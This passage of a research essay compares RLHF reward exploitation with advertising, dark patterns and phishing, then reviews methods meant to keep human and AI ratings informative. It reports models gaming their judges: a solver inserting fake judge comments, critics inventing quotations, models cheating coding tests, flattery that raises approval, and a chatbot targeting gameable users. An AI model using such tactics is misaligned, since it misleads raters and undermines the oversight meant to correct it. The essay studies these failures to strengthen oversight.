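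It is less clear that advertising makes people think a product is better. Laboratory studies since the 1970s have found that repeating a statement makes it seem truer. But in a 2009 paper, Robert Clark, Ulrich Doraszelski and Michaela Draganska followed more than 300 brands over several years and found that extra advertising raised awareness of a brand but had no significant effect on its perceived quality. Advertisers may not need to raise perceived quality, because the peanut butter buyers chose a familiar brand without much evidence that it was good.

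Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied website interfaces that confuse users or make it hard for them to do what they want. They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted it when the screen had simple accept and decline buttons. With a mildly manipulative design 26% accepted, and with an aggressive one, which put more screens between the user and the exit, 42% did. Raising the price had little effect on acceptance. Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company that wanted to keep its customers might prefer the mild one.

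In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tricks. Hiding information, asking confusingly worded questions and obstructing the exit worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not help. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, using a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie notices people saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the notice was neutral. Putting the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, and purely visual changes did less. Better-known firms got moderately higher rates of consent, which suggests that recognition has some influence too, though the draft is preliminary and familiar firms may also deserve more trust.

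In both studies, the designs that worked best made a relevant fact or option harder to find. An AI answer does the equivalent when it leaves out relevant information. Raters can discount a boastful tone if they notice it, but nothing in the answer shows them that a fact is missing.

### The cues that scams imitate

Fraudsters mostly use cues that guide people well in other situations. People usually benefit from following their bank's instructions, acting before an offer closes and considering what their colleagues have chosen. Security researchers call these cues authority, scarcity and social proof, terms from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of persuasion principles.

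*Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks* describes a drill at a multinational financial company that sent fake phishing emails to 56,000 employees. The emails offered a large discount at local restaurants. Some said that many colleagues had already used it (social proof), some said that places were limited (scarcity), and some appeared to come from a senior officer (authority). Social proof was the most effective, followed by authority and then scarcity. Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* covered 48 papers on similar experiments and found that an average of 21% of people fell for the email. At that rate, an attacker who emails ten employees has a 91% chance of fooling at least one, if they respond independently.

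There is poor evidence that scammers favour the cues that work best, as they would if they exploited heuristics efficiently. *A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails* (Zielinska, Welk and colleagues, 2016) classified 887 emails from three American universities and found that scarcity had become more common over the years and social proof less common. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) examined 300 phishing samples and found that authority and liking significantly predicted success, but scarcity, the most common tactic, did not. Scarcity also came last in the drill, and urgent messages failed in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

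Scammers may have good reasons to use it anyway. A deadline might stop victims from consulting a friend, which a study of clicks would not capture, and the best cue for a restaurant discount may not be the best for a fake invoice. But scammers may also just be copying one another. They see who pays but seldom run controlled comparisons, so they could keep using a weak tactic for years. These findings suggest that a market can be slow to reach the phishing equilibrium it tends toward.

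### Fraud losses and the value of an implausible story

Even inefficient exploitation of heuristics costs victims a lot of money. The FTC, the main American consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that people reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from a little over $12 billion in 2024. Impostors, who rely on borrowed authority, accounted for more than a million of the 3 million reports and over $3.5 billion of the losses. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion. Few victims report fraud to the authorities, so the FTC estimates that actual losses in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion.

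UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, separates frauds that deceive a person from those that get round a bank's security. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, where victims send the money themselves, rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Losses from unauthorised payments fell 5% but were still larger, at £703.4 million. Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 71% of authorised cases but only about a fifth of the losses, averaging roughly £670 per case. Investment frauds made up 6% of cases and 38% of losses, averaging almost £15,000 per case.

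These totals count only the times a cue misled someone. Nobody records how often people delete a fraudulent message, so the totals don't measure how reliable people's judgement is. They show, though, that a scammer can make a living from a few large successes.

Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* points out that scammers have a problem with false positives, people who reply and take up their time but never pay. This helps to explain why some scams are so unconvincing. A far-fetched story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the people the scammer wants.

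An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose each reply costs the scammer $50 in time and each victim eventually pays $2,000.

| Email | Replies | Victims among them | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5,000 | 90 | $180,000 | $250,000 | −$70,000 |
| Far-fetched | 200 | 60 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |

The far-fetched email loses a third of the victims but is much more profitable. Herley also shows that scammers do very badly when victims are rare. In one case, when victims are ten times rarer, a scammer finds 1,000 times fewer of them.

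Unlike the scammers Herley describes, a model trained on average approval would earn a low reward for a story that most raters found absurd. The training therefore favours errors that look plausible to nearly everyone. A model that can tell users apart does not need an absurd story to filter them. The therapy chatbot that learned to single out its few gameable users did not put off the others, and the extra conversations took almost no resources.

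### Why most purchases still go tolerably well

The simplest protection is that people buy many things repeatedly. A shopper who dislikes a brand of coffee can buy another next week, so the brand's owner loses more from a bad product than one sale. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to buyers who learn. If everyone faces the hidden charge T times and naive buyers pay it m times before they catch on, the share of naive buyers that guarantees an equilibrium with hidden prices rises from e/p̄ to

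(e/p̄) × (T/m)

In the hotel example e/p̄ is one half. With ten stays, the threshold is 62.5% if naive guests take eight stays to learn and 100% if they take five. So if guests learn fast enough, hidden fees are no longer guaranteed to survive. Gabaix and Laibson don't expect learning to end the practice, because new buyers arrive, old ones forget, and sellers invent new charges. They think a particular hidden fee has a life cycle, from a high price that few people notice to one that most people have learned to avoid.

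Reputation lets buyers learn from each other's experience. This makes honesty more profitable, but sellers can also exploit a good reputation. Akerlof and Shiller use the term "reputation mining" for relying on a good reputation to sell poor goods, as the credit rating agencies did with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Some cues are informative because they are expensive. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that advertising can indicate quality even if it contains no facts. Suppose it costs £5 to attract a new customer and each purchase brings £1 of profit. A seller whose customers each buy 20 times earns £20 per customer and can afford the campaign, while a seller whose customers never return earns £1 and loses money. The argument depends on repeat purchases, so it fails for an investment scam that takes £15,000 in a victim's first payment. It also fails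 when the cue is free, because sellers of bad products can then use it too.

The law can move the loss from the victim to somebody better placed to prevent it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, with the sender's and recipient's firms sharing the liability. Seers reports for Reuters that reimbursements are capped at £85,000 and that no other country has such a rule. According to the regulator (PSR, 2026), victims got back 88% of the money the rules covered in the first 18 months, and firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless.

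Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review found lower fraud losses in the scheme's first year. UK Finance reported a 19% rise for 2025, but its data cover a different period and include payments and accounts outside the scheme. Losses could also have risen less than they would have without the rules. The reimbursement rate is firmer evidence of who bears the loss than either figure, but it is weak evidence of how much fraud the rules prevented.

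Buyers also know that people are trying to persuade them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright named this persuasion knowledge in 1994, and argued that a tactic changes its meaning once the target recognises it as one. For example, a traveller who has seen "Only two rooms left" on every hotel site reads it as a sales technique rather than as useful news. This account fits Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that their aggressive design angered people and their mild one did not. The mild design also shows the limit of persuasion knowledge as a defence, because people can discount only the tactics they notice.

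### How far the comparison with RLHF holds

A training algorithm has no intent, unlike advertisers, who mean to persuade, and fraudsters, who mean to deceive. The market evidence suggests that this difference matters less than it seems, because competition can spread a profitable trick among firms that don't understand it. But the lack of a motive may weaken raters' defences. People usually start to use their persuasion knowledge when they think somebody wants something, and an assistant explaining tax law has no obvious reason to mislead.

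**Whose interests the optimiser serves.** The comparison with fraud overstates the danger here, because a fraudster profits only if the victim loses, while developers usually want correct answers. Wrong answers lose them customers and damage their reputation, so they pay for tests and expert raters. Developers are more like honest advertisers, but their interests still diverge from users' in places. Flattery can bring people back, as it did in the experiments on personal conflicts, so a developer who measures success by use may reward it without wanting anyone to be wrong.

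AI training can adapt to people's heuristics faster than advertisers or scammers can, so the comparison with them understates the danger. Suppose 5% of people who see an advertisement buy the product, and an advertiser wants to detect a version that raises this to 5.5%. A standard test needs about 30,000 viewers per version, so a million viewers are enough to compare about 33 versions. Scammers seem to have relied on scarcity for years without good evidence that it works. A reward model needs no viewers, and Gao and colleagues used one to compare tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt. Part of this advantage is illusory, however, because over-optimisation means that some of the winning answers would not impress a person.

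A shopper tastes the coffee, and a fraud victim eventually sees that the money is gone, but someone who reads a wrong answer about history may never find out. Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as car repairs. Answers that a rater cannot check are like car repairs, where repeat buying offers little protection. People who discover an error must also report it for the feedback to be corrected. The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, even though they had lost money. People who only received a bad answer have less reason to go back and change a thumbs-up.

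In standard RLHF, nothing takes back the reward for a wrong answer that a rater accepted. Under the British rules, by contrast, a payment firm can lose money on a transfer that its customer approved. A developer could copy this penalty only for errors that somebody eventually discovers. But developers can correct a misleading model more easily than authorities can stop fraud. The FTC says that action against foreign scammers is difficult and expensive, and that civil penalties will not always deter criminals. A developer who finds that a model misleads people can change the model's reward or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update within days.

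## Tests of ways to keep ratings informative

A developer can correct a misleading model after release only if somebody notices the errors. The developer can also make ratings a better measure of correctness by changing the rater, what the rater sees, or how the reward is calculated in training.

In principle, a cue stays valid under training if a model can produce it more easily by being right than by seeming right, so changes that rely on such cues should last. In RLHF, the difficulty of producing a cue depends mostly on how far the model must drift from the starting model to do so. A model can very easily add a confident tone to a wrong answer, but it is much harder to produce a quotation that a program has matched to its source if the source doesn't support the answer. The natural test is to train a model against the improved ratings and then measure the raters again, but most trials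 stop before that step.

### More time, practice and outside sources

Psychologists call an intervention that improves people's own skill in judging a "boost". Having people check claims against outside sources is an obvious candidate, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar. The study hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

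GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who did their own research were right 74% of the time, and those who had the suggestions were right 73% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

Searching did make both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for the right ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants who found support for any claim in an answer counted that support as evidence for the answer's conclusion. Confidence rose in the same way among a later wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

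GPT-4 didn't control the websites, so this cue was hard to fake, but the raters still used it poorly. The principle therefore also needs to require that raters can and do use the cue. Seeing the model's answer first may have been part of the problem. Ten other people answered the same questions by web search alone and averaged 73%, but with a much wider spread. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that raters should research a question before reading the answer, but the idea would be easy to test.

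Practice looks more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in the third, when the same pool had more experience. Some of this gain may be due to selection, because people who found the task hard had less reason to come back. Bonuses and feedback did not help people spot AI-written profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the profiles offered so little to learn from, whereas a fact-checker can find a page that shows whether a claim is true.

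Neither study trained a model on its raters' ratings. Raters who look things up would give lower ratings to checkable falsehoods, so a model trained on their ratings might move towards claims that nobody can look up.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what an AI assistant should show a rater. Their assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times, and its confidence is the share of valid runs that agree with the majority. The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of this output.

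The most important comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Where the assistant's verdict was right, raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where it was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra help.

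This fits the principle fairly well. An assistant can produce a verdict and a plausible explanation whether or not it has found anything, but the quotations came word for word from web pages. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that a real quotation can still be irrelevant or come from an unreliable page.

Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the assistant rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest with the help of its evidence. The assistant alone reached 87.7%, so dividing the work removed nearly three in ten of its errors. But in the third wave, when raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

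A policy trained on these combined ratings could gain reward from any error that the assistant confidently accepted, because people would see only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues did not train a policy this way.

### Critiques written by models

An assistant can also point out faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. The measurements suggest that even large models may detect faults that they don't mention in their critiques.

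Critiques raise the same problem as answers, because a rater has to judge whether a critique is right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got round this by planting the errors. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes an explanation of it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
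2. Models write several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor rates the critiques, knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and training moves the critic towards critiques that score highly.
5. When the critic is in use, a search compares 28 samples and picks one by its reward plus a bonus for each passage of code it comments on.

Step 1 makes it easy to tell a critic that found the bug from one that only sounds thorough. When McAleese and colleagues used code without planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse. This is some of the most direct support for the principle because the raters and the task stayed the same and only the ease of checking changed.

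CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called flawless.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, more often in longer critiques. Contractors working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors who planted bugs adapted to the critic by looking for errors it missed, and they received two updated versions of it along the way. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a model to write code that would get past raters who use a critic.

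Whether critiques help seems to depend on how willing the rater is to check them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the solver's defence. The judge rejected hardly any more correct solutions than it did without the critic.

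In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking after the critic gave its opinion, which it treated as testimony. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these causes from general differences in ability. Their results suggest testing a critic before relying on it, using problems with known answers to see whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

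### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to discourage false claims, because an opponent can expose them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known early success. Two copies of a strong model argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read. A program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge could spot invented ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate, up from 60% without it, and a weaker model acting as judge was right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

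Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates, where an opponent could reply. But when the judge heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, a more persuasive adviser made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

Much of the benefit of debate may have come from access to the text. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Verified quotations would have stopped the fabricated statistics that misled an evaluator in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, but a debater can still quote a real sentence out of context and hope the opponent doesn't point this out.

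Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

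These results are weaker than they look. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages suggest groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. A judge who is right 58% of the time on two-option questions also still makes many mistakes. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

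Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges a minority that was right gave up its position more often than a minority that was wrong, even when it had been more confident. In diverse panels this pattern reversed.

As judges, weaker language models gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This matters for training because developers can't pay people to judge millions of debates and would need models to do it.

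*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debaters and judges of different strengths. Stronger judges reached the right verdict more often, but stronger deceptive debaters did not win more often. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. The study also used existing models as debaters, without training them against the judge.

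### Debate under continued training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They used mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the reward so that they could measure how far the judge's approval drifted from correctness.

1. A model writes a solution. Its private reasoning stays hidden.
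2. The same model, with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. A weaker model, which training never changes, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the votes accept the solution, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.
5. Training updates the model in both roles.

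For comparison, they trained a solver against the same judge without a critic. The judge's approval rose while its verdicts became less accurate, and the share of correct solutions eventually fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

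With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the known answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the small difference in its height, because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

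The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so at any given step the solver in the debate had been optimised less. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless, but it would less easily explain the higher peak.

Debate also rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew long, and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end, because it was rewarded for attacking them. The researchers also used known answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict. This critic improved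 only slowly, although the same model easily learned to recognise which solutions were right.

Against a weaker judge, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. The principle explains this well, since an invented flaw puts the critic at no greater disadvantage than a real one when the judge can't tell them apart. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness, but the solver also began using capital letters and accusations in its replies.

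However, solvers can improve even when a critic misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. This can happen because training depends on which answers get more reward than others. Suppose a bluffing critic leads the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions but is still four times as likely to accept a correct one as a wrong one. A cue that has become misleading in absolute terms can therefore still improve a policy, so the principle is too strict as a guide to training.

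The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters usually do in ordinary RLHF, than when it judged one at a time. Asking the solver to lay out its work in numbered steps also failed, as accuracy was lower and soon declined further. The judge was a language model and the subject was mathematics, so these results don't show that human raters should stop comparing answers.

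### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Numbered steps make an answer look checkable, but a policy can number the steps of a wrong answer just as easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that are actually easier to check, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model then learns a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The verifier trains again on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

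This procedure includes an opponent that adapts. Each round makes the easiest ways of seeming right less effective, because the verifier has just been trained on cases where they failed. As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky model's answers. Unlike the verifier, they had not adapted to its tricks. This training therefore protects human raters only if the developer uses the helpful model and can be sure that it is the helpful one. Elasky and colleagues add that the method rewards easy-to-follow reasoning more than true conclusions. It also needs questions with known answers, at least in training, so its value for medical or legal questions depends on whether writing checkable answers carries over to them.

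### Penalising agreement and length

If raters prefer agreement, a developer can subtract that preference from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that prevents training from making sycophancy worse. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts where the user's belief is false, the corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ A(x, y), with λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

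where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Of all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer earned 0.5 more than every correction. The formula therefore gives a penalty of exactly 0.5, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model.

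A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average. They derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The difficulty is in measuring A. An answer can endorse a belief by what it chooses to mention, and a detector may take this for neutrality. Suppose a detector misses one in five of the agreeing answers because their endorsement is soft. The penalty then applies only to the other four:

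| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreement without a penalty | With a perfect detector | With a detector that misses soft endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 49% |
| 6 | 90% | 30% | 67% |

At a β of 6, soft endorsement makes up 83% of the remaining agreement, compared with 20% before training. The penalty reduces the reward for open agreement more than for soft endorsement, which also pleases the user. A developer using the same detector would measure a fall in sycophancy.

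The detector must also distinguish false beliefs from true ones, because penalising all agreement would include penalising a model for agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues found a similar side effect when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

Correcting for length and style has the same weakness. Earlier attempts to remove reward models' preference for length also made the models somewhat worse at judging responses, or overcorrected. Blocking one superficial cue can also leave others available. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, a 150-word limit stopped critics from winning by writing at length, but they used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The limit also prevented them from explaining subtle errors properly.

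### Automatic checks in place of ratings

For some tasks a program can replace the rater. Persuasive wording can't make a program accept a wrong number, so most of the cues that sway people no longer help the policy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, checking the final answer against the known one gave the best results of all the rewards they tried. It also produced a much larger gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones than the AI judge did, and they don't know why. A check of the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

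Tests of computer programs are less secure, because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. Suppose a wrong program has a 70% chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It will pass two tests 49% of the time, but 34 tests only about once in 185,000 attempts. This helps explain why rewarding programs for passing two easy tests improved correctness so little in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

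More tests make a wrong program less likely to pass by accident, but a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs still passes all 34. Højmark and colleagues' study included a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The tests can also be faulty. Elasky and colleagues took their programming problems from a revised collection, whose makers had added tests because the old ones let wrong programs through.

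The principle implies that an automatic check is only as good as the easiest way to pass it. Developers can make that way harder by using tests the policy has never encountered and by changing the tests during training. They would still need people to read some of the programs that pass, because a test can't detect a trick that its author did not foresee.

### Raters who did not write the prompt

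The easiest change might be to have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that authors' ratings of answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models. Nobody has yet tested this by training otherwise identical models, one on authors' ratings and the other on independent raters'. Independent raters would be less likely to share an author's misconception, but they may like supportive answers just as much.

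How much independent raters help depends on how common the misconception is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer over a correction 75% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose it 35% of the time. Take a policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and train it with β at 2:

| Who rates the answers | Share choosing the agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
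|---|---|---|
| The authors, who all hold the belief | 75% | 79% |
| Strangers, 80% of whom share it | 67% | 64% |
| Strangers, 30% of whom share it | 47% | 25% |

Independent raters would correct a mistake peculiar to the author, such as a misremembered date, but would do much less about a popular misconception.

The evidence from Chatbot Arena is suggestive at best, because the collections of ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differed in too many ways. A cleaner test would have the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers rate the same pairs of answers, then train one reward model on each group's ratings.

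Raters who didn't write the prompt also have a disadvantage, because they don't know what the user needed. A user who asks for a short explanation suitable for a nervous patient can tell whether the answer would do, while other raters have to guess. A developer could ask users whether an answer addressed their problem, and ask independent raters with access to sources whether it was true.
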